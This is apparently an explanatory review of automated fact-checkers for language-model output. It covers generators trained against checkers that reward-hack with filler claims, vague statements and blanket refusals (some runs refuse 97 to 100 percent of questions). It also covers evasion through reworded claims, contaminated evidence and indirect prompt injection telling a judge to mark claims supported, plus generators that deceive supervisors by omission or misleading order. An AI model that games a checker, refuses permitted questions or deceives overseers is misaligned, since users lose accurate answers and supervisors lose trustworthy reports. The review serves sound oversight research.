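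Each claim must also be paired with a real opposite. A model might pair "Curie shared the 1903 prize with Pierre" with "Curie shared the 1903 prize with Becquerel". Both are true, so a checker that correctly accepted both would seem to contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues mostly built their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but a checker in real use would have to generate them.

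#### Planted errors

Developers can test a checker by hiding known false claims among the ones it examines, as researchers do with human reviewers. This measures the checker's overall error rate, but not necessarily its error rate on the generator's mistakes. For example, swapping two names at random creates an error that the generator may never have made and that the checker may easily spot.

A better test is to collect real mistakes that people have found in the generator's answers and count how many the checker catches. The collection shouldn't come only from claims the checker flagged, since that would leave out the errors the two models share. Planting errors in whole answers, instead of adding them to a finished list of claims, also tests whether the splitter extracts them.

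#### Human samples of accepted claims

To find shared errors, people have to review claims that both models accepted, and they can find more by starting with the most doubtful ones. Gorbett and colleagues used two probes of the models' internal activity to rank jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. In the top tenth, 23 percent of the claims were false, compared with 10 percent in a random sample. The ranking needed no new labels, but it did require access to the models' internal activity.

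A classifier trained specifically to find false agreements did better in some cases. On simple factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of its ranking found 78 percent of the shared errors. That fell to 38 percent when the researchers trained it on other datasets, and for some pairs of models its ranking on an unfamiliar dataset was worse than random. Such a classifier may therefore miss kinds of error that it wasn't trained on.

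Reviewers find more errors in a ranked sample, but they also need a random sample to estimate how many errors there are overall. Using a model as the judge can reduce the number of claims people have to check. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 3,000 human-checked claims without a judge would still need at least 1,500 with such a judge.

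## Training a model against the checker

Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train the generator to make fewer errors. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a model can often raise its score without becoming more accurate. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### From verdicts to a training signal

One approach uses *preference pairs*. The generator writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and training, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the model more likely to write the better answer in a pair and less likely to write the worse one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had a model write ten answers per question and paired the two with the largest gap in factual precision. The two answers could differ in length by at most 10 percent. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because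 they leave out false statements, so without this limit DPO teaches the model to write much less.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and the checker's score is the reward. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This requires a fast checker. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, so checking 16,000 answers (four to each of 4,000 questions) one after another would take 22 days. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or less than a day in total.

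A checker's errors matter more in training than in measurement. Wrong verdicts can cancel out in an average score, but in training the model learns to write more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Suppose a checker misses only 2 percent of false claims, but nearly all the ones it misses are vague. Its average scores would be accurate enough for comparing models, but training against it would push a model towards vague false claims, which can happen without any intention to deceive.

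### A reward that pays for filler

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward for GRPO, and later researchers call the method FactGRPO. With *S* and *T* again standing for the supported and extracted claims, the reward is

*S*/(1 + *T*) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μw*.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, *w* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead. The main version sets *λ* to 0 and *μ* to 0.1, which removes the detail term.

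The table shows how the precision term changes when a model edits an answer with one false claim.

| Version of the answer | Supported / all claims | *S*/(1 + *T*) |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 9/10 | 0.818 |
| False claim deleted | 9/9 | 0.900 |
| False claim corrected | 10/10 | 0.909 |
| Ten true but irrelevant claims added | 19/20 | 0.905 |
| Twenty true but irrelevant claims added | 29/30 | 0.935 |
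| Cut to one true claim | 1/1 | 0.500 |

True claims that add nothing to the answer are *filler claims*. Adding ten of them raises the term from 0.82 to 0.90, slightly more than deleting the error would and almost as much as correcting it. The relevance term should discourage this, but it adds at most 0.1 to the reward. If the judge approved the original answer but rejected it because of the filler, ten filler claims would lower the total reward from 0.92 to 0.90, but twenty would raise it to 0.94.

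Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this behaviour in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

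| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at the checker's results would probably have chosen the version trained for precision and detail. It had the highest precision and many more supported claims than the original model, but GPT-4o chose its answers least often. The version trained with the relevance term instead of the detail term had precision 23.1 points higher than the original model and 23 percent more supported claims, and GPT-4o chose its answers slightly more often than the original model's. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8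 percent, but GPT-4o chose its answers only 37.8 percent of the time.

These are large gains, but no humans checked the answers. Training and the final test both used VeriScore, though with different underlying models.

### Five methods on a common benchmark

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports the first independent reproduction of FactGRPO and four other methods. Of these four, FLAME uses preference pairs ranked by precision, and FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers, and both give credit for declining to answer.

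None of the five fully reproduced its published results in its original setup. FactAlign's released model still beat the model it started from by 2.7 points of F1@100, and FLAME improved accuracy on biographies, though its answers were less helpful than its developers had reported.

Amatya and colleagues then used each method to train Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results on the same questions. In the table, the second figure in each pair is precision after a language model removed the irrelevant claims. Alpaca-Fact contains everyday requests for information, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

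| Method | Precision, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% → 37.2% | 10.1% → 9.7% | 17.0% |

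No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model. FAITH's high precision on biographies came from one-sentence answers with an average of 0.4 supported claims. The only other significant gain was in FactGRPO's F1 on biographies after the relevance filter, which was 0.342 compared with 0.325.

Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that wrote at length. FactGRPO's precision fell the most on Alpaca-Fact, where it went from slightly above the untrained model's to slightly below it.

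Filler appeared in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies, and biographies with more filler tended to receive higher rewards. In one answer from an earlier run without the relevance term, the model wrote that it knew nothing about a garden designer named Diego Suarez and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term.

However, this doesn't show that training caused the filler. Other models that wrote at length included filler in up to 46 percent of their biographies. The filter also removed fewer supported claims per biography from FactGRPO (1.1 on average) than from the untrained model (1.4). FactGRPO's developers found better evidence that training can make answers less relevant. When they left out the relevance term, GPT-4o no longer favored their model's answers.

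#### Limits of the reproduction

Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 training steps, compared with about 3,706 in the original run, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model hardly learned to increase its reward. The result is therefore weak evidence of what full training would achieve.

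The other comparisons have limits too. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once on the common model, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. They also had to replace missing data and reward models, and only one of the five original teams had replied to their questions.

The measurements are also uncertain. Two people independently labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed, the relevance filter was correct on 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore probably overstated. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points, more than the difference between any two methods that wrote at length.

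Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also did not find FactGRPO's gain in precision. In *Only Say What You Know*, they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a similar reward. Its precision went from 62.9 to 63.0 percent, while its recall rose from 67.7 to 80.6 percent, so the model wrote more without becoming more accurate. However, they ran this test as a baseline for their own method and may have put less effort into tuning it.

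### Short answers, refusals and vagueness

Models can also raise their precision by saying less. In an extreme case, FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to three. This probably came mainly from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated short answers to trivia questions, rather than from reward hacking, because the answers were already that short when that stage ended. But a developer who looked only at precision on biographies would have ranked FAITH first.

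Refusals can also raise a score. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for trying is

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1.

This is higher than the 1 point for declining only if *p* is above two thirds, so refusing everything is a good strategy on hard questions. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100 percent of questions. In a run that followed the published recipe more closely, it refused about 0.2 percent.

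KnowRL's released model had a different problem. On 500 factual questions, its refusal rate rose from 10 to 93 percent, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent because the metric leaves out refusals, so the two correct answers were divided by only 35 attempts.

Vagueness is harder to measure because a vague answer can still be long. "Marie Curie received major awards for her scientific work" is safer than a sentence that names the years and co-winners. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with VeriScore as its reward tended to write general statements that were trivially true. Its score on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare the quality of answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

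### Attempts to repair the reward

#### Requiring relevance

When FactGRPO's developers added the relevance term, precision fell by only 1.6 points and GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the original's. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the term, but their runs might have been too short to show one.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a stricter reward, which gives an answer −1 if it fails tests that include relevance. If the answer passes, each true claim adds 0.4 points and each false one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60 percent likely to be true. True filler also earns points. An answer with nine true claims and one false one gets 3 points, and adding ten true filler claims would raise that to 7. The relevance test therefore has to catch the filler, but a test as unreliable as Amatya and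 colleagues' filter would also penalise useful details.

Liu and Wang report 65.9 percent accuracy on biographies for their method, compared with 47.1 percent for FactGRPO. But they took that 47.1 percent from the FactGRPO paper, in which the untrained model scored 25.9 percent. The same untrained model scored 45.7 percent in Liu and Wang's tests. Each method gained about 20 points over its starting point, so the comparison doesn't show that either is better.

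#### Removing repeated and trivial claims

*Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) filters the list of claims before the judge sees it. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person. It then selects the set of claims that has the highest total weight without any claim in the set implying another.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts.

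| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Core changes scores much less for ordinary text. When Wanner and colleagues applied it to biographies not written to fool the checker, FActScore changed by less than two percent with most methods of splitting the text into claims, and by almost four percent with one method.

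These results are good, but Jiang and colleagues tested Core only as a measure, not as a training reward. Core probably wouldn't catch all filler, such as the facts about garden designers, which are neither repeated nor obvious from knowing that Diego Suarez is a person. Jiang and colleagues describe an optional relevance weight that could remove such claims, but the result would then depend again on judging relevance correctly.

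#### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, which gives an answer 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the whole answer at once instead of counting claims. An answer with one contradicted claim gets 0 however many true claims surround it, so a model can't make up for an error by adding filler.

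Training lowered the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. With VeriScore as the reward instead, the share fell to 40.6 percent. The AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.9. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the lost claims were wrong.

A model can still earn the reward by saying so little that no retrieved document contradicts it. Training therefore penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. The reward also accepts invented details that no retrieved document contradicts, which could be a serious problem for obscure subjects.

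Luo and colleagues found much smaller gains when they used Binary RAR as a baseline. Precision rose from 60.2 to 62.7 percent for Qwen3-8B and fell from 62.9 to 62.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

#### Rewarding what the model already knows

A model may leave out a fact it knows, or state something it doesn't know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, try to correct both problems. They have the original model answer each question eight times, then they check the claims in its answers against Wikipedia and put the supported ones in a checklist. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true. The reward combines how much of the checklist an answer covers, how accurately it states the checklist's facts, and the average of the small model's estimates for the answer's claims.

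On questions based on Wikipedia articles, Qwen2.5-14B's precision rose from 43.5 to 55.2 percent and its recall from 66.1 to 68.1 percent. When the truth estimate was the only factual reward, precision reached 72.4 percent but recall fell to 36.9 percent. The checklist therefore keeps the model from becoming too cautious.

This method needs no searches during training, so each step is about eight times faster than with FActScore. But it can't teach the model new facts, and the checklist omits anything important that the original model left out of all eight answers.

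#### Calibration-aware generation

Luo and colleagues' method, from May 2026, trains a model to label the reliability of its own reasoning before it answers. VeriScore first checks each step of the model's reasoning, and steps with too few supported claims get the label "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to leave out or soften anything that depends on those steps. The model learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer. In a second stage, smaller models learn from a larger model already trained this way.

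For Qwen3-8B, the first stage raised precision from 60.2 to 70.8 percent but lowered recall from 79.4 to 73.1 percent. After the second stage, precision was 69.7 percent and recall 76.8 percent. For the three Qwen models that Luo and colleagues measured, final answers were 56 to 63 percent shorter.

The model has less chance to exploit the checker here, because VeriScore labels a fixed set of examples and doesn't reward new answers during training. But VeriScore also measured the final results, using GPT-5 as its underlying model, so although the gains may be real, a different checker or human reviewers would need to confirm them.

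### Using the same checker to measure the result

Once a developer has trained a model against a checker, a better score from that checker is no longer independent evidence of improvement. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 claims are false and the checker catches 18 of them. If training removes exactly those 18 claims, the checker will find no errors, but 2 of the remaining 82 claims will still be false (2.4%, down from 20%). The checker's catch rate will have fallen from 90% to zero, but a developer who used the old catch rate to correct the reported error rate would still conclude that there were no errors.

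Chen, Kulikov and colleagues changed the model inside their checker, VeriScore, for their final test. This helps if the generator has learned the quirks of one judge, but it solves only part of the problem. Both versions of VeriScore count irrelevant true claims as successes, so padding an answer with them would raise both scores.

The checker's verdicts may remain more reliable than its score. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, among claims on which the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of those it accepted. Filler, short answers and refusals all raise a score even when the judge makes no mistakes, so a supervisor could still use the list of refuted claims when precision has become misleading. But the published audit combines all six models, and training had barely raised FactGRPO's reward, so the audit can't show whether the verdicts would stay accurate after much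 heavier training.

A model trained against a checker needs a test that wasn't used in training. A second checker should use different sources and a different scoring method, and people should still check a sample of the claims that the original checker accepted. Developers should also report the number of relevant supported claims and the refusal rate. These figures would have exposed FAITH's three-word biographies and KnowRL's two correct answers.

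These tests stay independent only if developers don't use them to decide when to stop training or which version to keep. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any of the model's general ability scores fell by more than 10 percent, so Binary RAR's stable AlpacaEval score may partly reflect that rule.

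## Deliberate evasion and contaminated evidence

A generator can learn during training to exploit a checker without intending to deceive. Someone who evades the checker deliberately can also study it for weak points and keep trying. If a checker accepts 2 percent of false claims, a person who submits 50 variations of one has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that a checker can withstand deliberate evasion.

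### Who might want false content to pass

A user may want a "supported" label on a false answer before publishing it. An outside party, such as a company selling a useless product, may put up web pages to mislead any checker that reads them. The generator may also try to mislead its supervisors, which is the hardest case for scalable oversight.

| Who | What they control | What researchers have tested | What remains mostly argument |
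|---|---|---|---|
| A user | The prompt, and sometimes the claim | Claims worded to fool checkers | Prompts designed to get a generator's false answer past a checker |
| An outside party | Web pages | Misleading documents in test collections | Sustained campaigns against a checker in real use |
| The generator | The whole answer | Misleading answers from models under pressure to deceive | A generator that knows about the checker and adapts to it |

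*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) counts 53 published kinds of attack: 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence and two change both. Researchers had developed defences against only 13 of the 53. Many of the experiments used FEVER and language models much older than today's chatbots, so their results may overstate or understate the danger to a current checker.

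### Wording that distorts extraction or search

Rewording a false claim can make it harder to check without changing what it means to a reader. Liu and colleagues report that rewriting FEVER claims in casual language cut one search tool's recall, the share of relevant pages it found, from 90 to 72.2 percent. One type of trick claim led several checkers to wrong verdicts more than 80 percent of the time on average. The FactEval benchmark applied 17 kinds of small changes to claims, such as typos, and every language model tested was vulnerable to some of them.

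Most of these experiments gave the checker a single finished claim. When a checker examines a whole answer, the splitter first rewrites the text as separate claims. This might correct typos and slang before the search, but it might also drop a qualifier or discard an ambiguous sentence that contains the falsehood, and the ambiguity may be deliberate.

Wording matters less when a checker can turn a claim into arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that compares financial claims with companies' filings and uses a mathematical solver to reach a verdict. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92. Few claims in a typical chatbot answer are this easy to formalise.

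### Misleading documents and hidden instructions

*Evidence contamination* is the presence of misleading documents in the collection that a checker searches. Such a document may not need to make a convincing case. Pavlíček and colleagues' small collections lacked the evidence to settle some Wikipedia claims. For 26 of these claims, the collection included sentences about a related claim, which nobody had planted to deceive the checker, and it wrongly reached a verdict on 15 of them. It made the same mistake on only one of the 39 claims for which the collection had nothing on the subject.

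Deliberate contamination seems to exploit the same weakness. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which accuracy fell as researchers added more fabricated documents. Claims without enough genuine evidence were especially vulnerable, and many new or obscure claims lack that evidence.

Contamination can also affect a checker through its training data. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, added five misleading sentences for each training claim to two collections of web reports. These sentences made up 3.1 and 7.4 percent of the collections but up to 35.2 percent of the top search results. On LIAR-RAW, which has six truthfulness labels, the contamination roughly halved the F1 of a model trained to give verdicts. On RAWFC, which has three labels, F1 fell by about 0.04, similar to the variation between training runs.

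However, Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the training evidence, and the model judged test claims using clean evidence. Many checkers prompt an existing language model without training it. The experiment doesn't show how much contaminated web search results would mislead these checkers.

A retrieved page can also contain hidden instructions, such as telling the judge to mark a claim as supported. This is called *indirect prompt injection*, and it works when a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to evaluate. Qazi and colleagues warn that language models may be more exposed to it than the simpler classifier they tested, but they didn't measure the effect. Restricting the judge to returning a verdict would limit the damage, though the verdict could still be wrong.

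*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) points out that filters for hidden instructions can't stop a page that only makes false claims. A page that falsely offers a refund contains no command to detect, and its wording may be indistinguishable from that of an honest offer.

### Defences against contaminated evidence

#### Filtering out sentences that don't fit

Qazi and colleagues also developed a filter called GLAD, which takes 20 retrieved sentences and keeps the 10 least suspicious. It gives each sentence two suspicion scores and averages them. The first rises as the sentence's embedding becomes less similar, on average, to those of the other retrieved sentences. The second is higher when the sentence's vocabulary is far from that of the largest group of sentences, or when the sentence belongs to a small group. The table gives average F1 over five runs, using two embedding models for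 the search.

| Dataset and embedding model | Clean evidence | Contaminated | Contaminated, with GLAD | Misleading sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 85% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 86% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 70% |

On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73 to 80 percent of the lost F1. It needs no extra model calls and changed F1 by at most 0.012 on clean collections, so a developer could leave it on permanently.

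The removal rates are less impressive than they look, because discarding half the sentences at random would remove about 50 percent of the misleading ones. Suppose 7 of 20 retrieved sentences are misleading. A filter that discards half the sentences and catches 70 percent of the misleading ones removes about five of them, along with five genuine sentences. About two of the 10 that remain are misleading.

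GLAD also treats disagreement with the other sentences as a warning sign. If most pages repeat the same error, as they may with a new rumour, the one accurate page will look suspicious.

No one tried to evade GLAD, either. One language model wrote all the misleading sentences, without any information about the filter. An older filter, RAGDefender, had reportedly identified contaminated passages with 94 percent accuracy in its developers' tests. It caught only 27 to 38 percent of these more fluent sentences. GLAD could do similarly badly against an opponent who knows how it works.

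#### Checking the claim and its source

Schlichtkrull proposes that an AI agent treat what it reads as claims to check. The agent would choose which claims are worth checking, search for other evidence, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain its decision to the user.

To test part of this idea, he gave 19 models 60 scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document about a subject such as health, finance or charity. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for a user. It then faced the same decision with a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. These are some of the results:

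| Model | Misleading documents passed on | With a fact-check | With a source warning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate without help, and Command R+ was among the three models with the highest. Source warnings helped every model more than fact-checks did. Larger models weren't consistently more careful.

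The fact-checks and warnings were correct because Schlichtkrull prepared them himself. The experiment therefore shows that these 2025 models could use good evidence, but not whether an agent could have found it. The published rates also cover only misleading documents, so a model that rejected every document would have scored perfectly.

The extra searches would add cost and delay, and some would fail. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems at the time judged only 60 to 65 percent of real-world claims correctly, and that an opponent could contaminate their evidence too. Fake charities are a particular concern because donors want to act quickly after a disaster, before reliable reports exist. Without help, the models passed on an average of 99.5 percent of the misleading charity documents.

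#### Limiting the influence of any one source

A judge that reads all the evidence together may let one persuasive page outweigh several accurate ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) instead proposes dividing the retrieved passages into groups, having a model answer from each group alone, and combining the answers so that a few bad ones have limited effect.

The simplest version for a claim checker is a majority vote. Suppose ten separate passages produce eight verdicts of "refuted" and two of "supported". If an opponent replaced two of the accurate passages, the vote would still be six to four, but replacing three would produce a tie. The verdict is safe from *k* replaced passages as long as it leads by more than 2*k* votes.

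This protection is weaker when few passages bear on the claim. If one accurate page refutes a claim and nine are irrelevant, one misleading page is enough to tie the vote, because irrelevant pages don't count. Checking pages in separate groups also makes it harder to verify claims that require combining facts from several pages. Copies of the same article should share a single vote.

In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), judging passages separately cut the success rate of planted passages from 57.5 to 38.2 percent. A combination of defences cut it to 21.3 percent but took 11 times as long.

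### True statements that create a false impression

Better evidence can't help when every claim in an answer is true. Consider these two sentences:

> Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The French Academy of Sciences voted against admitting her.

Suppose an answer says that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, and then that the French Academy of Sciences rejected her for membership. Readers will probably assume that she had already won both prizes when the Academy voted, but the vote took place in January 1911, months before she won the second. A checker would mark both claims as supported and give the answer a factual precision of 100 percent, whichever order the sentences were in.

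*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content that implies something false or unsupported. *SoK* adds that splitting a text into claims may keep each statement true but lose what the statements imply together. The implied claim then never appears on the list of claims, so the judge does not check it.

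#### Order and cause

MontageLie, a 2025 benchmark, tests this weakness with deceptive stories made only by rearranging true statements. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random deceptive text as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 50 percent, and existing methods scored below 65 percent, whether they judged the whole text or each claim separately.

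The benchmark's developers also built DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as the facts. It beat earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 percent. A gain of that size from a score below 65 percent would still leave many deceptive texts undetected.

Other methods check stated relations between events. Magomere and colleagues' splitter lists causes, time sequences, comparisons and other relations before it splits a sentence, so that it can turn these relations into claims. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025), in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, compare the chain of causes and effects in a claim with the chain in the evidence. Both approaches could catch a relation stated with "because" or "after". The Curie example contains neither word, so the checker would also have to infer what readers will assume.

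According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most checkers still treat an answer as a flat list of facts. The few that go further tend to add only one feature, such as the order of events or the importance of each fact.

#### Omission

An answer can also mislead by leaving out a fact, and judges are poor at noticing this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared accurate medical notes with copies that contained one error. Eight judge designs scored the flawed copy lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained added or altered information. When information was missing, they did so only 50 to 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

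Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version, which used a single prompt, flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of complete notes. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6 percent of notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of complete notes, and it cost about ten times as much when there was one note per consultation. Neither version worked when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. These omissions weren't attempts to deceive, and someone hiding a fact on purpose could make the omission even harder to notice.

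Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, use a similar approach to detect deception. They split the information given to the generator into single facts and weight each from 1 to 3 by its importance. A model then scores how far the answer omits the fact, distorts it, shifts attention away from it or makes it vague. Each score ranges from 0 to 1. With *w* as a fact's weight and *m* as the average of its four scores, the overall score is

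Σ *wm* / Σ *w*.

Suppose an answer omits one decisive fact and handles two minor ones correctly. If the omission scores 1 and everything else 0, the decisive fact has an average of 0.25, and the overall score is (3 × 0.25)/(3 + 1 + 1), or 0.15. The generator can't lower the score by adding filler, because the facts come from the source material. But ten more minor facts in that material would lower it to 0.05, so a serious omission could barely affect the score when the source document is long.

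Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 answers from DeepSeek-R1 in scenarios that encouraged deception, such as pressure on a financial adviser to misrepresent risk. With GPT-4o as the judge, DECOR's AUROC was 93.5 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for the best competing method and 89.9 percent for asking GPT-4o whether the answer was deceptive. DECOR's AUROC fell to 89.1 percent when the source was not split into facts, so splitting appears to help here.

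DECOR did much worse on conversations with several turns, scoring 65.4 percent. The best competitor scored 59.7 percent, but the test had only 47 conversations, and the difference was within the variation between runs. None of DECOR's four scores is designed specifically to detect misleading order or false causes.

Both methods need source material to compare the answer with. A supervisor has this when an agent summarises files or search results, but usually not when a chatbot answers from memory. Omission alone also doesn't prove deception. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight types of omission in news, such as leaving out background, risks or who was responsible, and finds that one of them, simplifying complex issues, is more common in real news than in misinformation. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) tries to reconstruct the missing fact by comparing an article with related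 coverage. *RCMN* (2026) found that without such outside information, models are less reliable at explaining how a message misleads when the explanation depends on something omitted.

### Testing a checker before relying on it

A developer can change one thing at a time and see whether the checker responds correctly.

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Reword a claim without changing its meaning | The verdict stays the same |
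| Edit the evidence to say the opposite | The verdict reverses |
| Remove the passage that settles the claim | The checker abstains |
| Add related passages that don't settle the claim | The verdict stays the same |
| Add a few misleading passages | The verdict stays the same, or the checker abstains |
| Put true events in a misleading order, or omit a decisive fact | The checker flags the answer |

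The second test shows whether the judge uses the evidence at all. Liu and colleagues describe models that learned to associate phrases such as "did not" with a particular FEVER label. On claims and evidence designed to remove these clues, their accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to below 60 percent.

Reworded claims used to test a checker need checking too, because a different verdict may be correct if the rewrite changes a date or drops a condition. *AtomEval* (2026) splits the original and the rewrite into simple facts and tests whether the rewrite preserves what was claimed. Excluding invalid rewrites keeps them from being counted as failures of the checker.

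The tests should also include true claims and honest documents. If a misleading page changes the result, a record of each stage's output shows whether a search filter or a better judge is more likely to help.

Developers may tune a checker to pass a fixed set of tests, so they should also reserve some types of attack for testing and have testers who know the defences try to defeat them. Liu and colleagues found no common benchmark for comparing checkers' robustness, so a claim that a checker is "robust" means little without a description of what the testers knew and could change.

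Developers should report the worst result as well as the average, and how many attempts testers needed to get a false claim accepted. If testers needed thousands, limiting repeated submissions could help against users who try the same thing. It would do little against a misleading web page, which stays available to every search.

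## Stronger models and outputs with no published evidence

Even if nobody tries to fool a checker, the models it checks may become more capable than it is. The argument for using a weaker model as the checker is that reading evidence is easier than producing an answer. To write the Curie answer, a model has to recall or find her prizes, their dates and the people she shared them with. To check the claim about Debierne, the checker only has to read that Curie's share of the 1911 prize was 1/1.

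Checking claims against retrieved evidence works when someone has published the evidence, the search finds it, and a short passage is enough to confirm or refute the claim. Otherwise, checking a claim can be harder than writing it. A model can write "No trial has found that this drug damages the liver" in a second, but a checker would have to find every trial of the drug to confirm it.

### Small checkers

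*ClaimCheck* (2025) puts the cost of checking 100 claims on the web at about $1 with small models, compared with $3 for GPT-4o with web search. On simple claims, small checkers can also be nearly as accurate as much larger models. MiniCheck, a family of small models released in 2024, decides whether a document supports a claim. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a MiniCheck model with under a billion parameters judged 83.1 percent of about 3,000 biography claims correctly, compared with 84.3 percent for GPT-4o.

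The gap is wider when a claim takes several steps of reasoning. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model with OpenAI's o1, prompted with nine worked examples. They also trained a small model, ClearCheck, on 25,200 extra claims that need facts from several documents. The table gives F1 averaged over the two labels.

| Claims | MiniCheck | ClearCheck | o1 |
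|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact: mostly summaries and model-written answers | 82.0 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| SciFact: scientific claims | 89.8 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Hover: facts from several Wikipedia pages | 74.9 | 81.0 | 85.3 |
| CoverBench: complex material such as financial tables | 59.3 | 66.0 | 75.1 |

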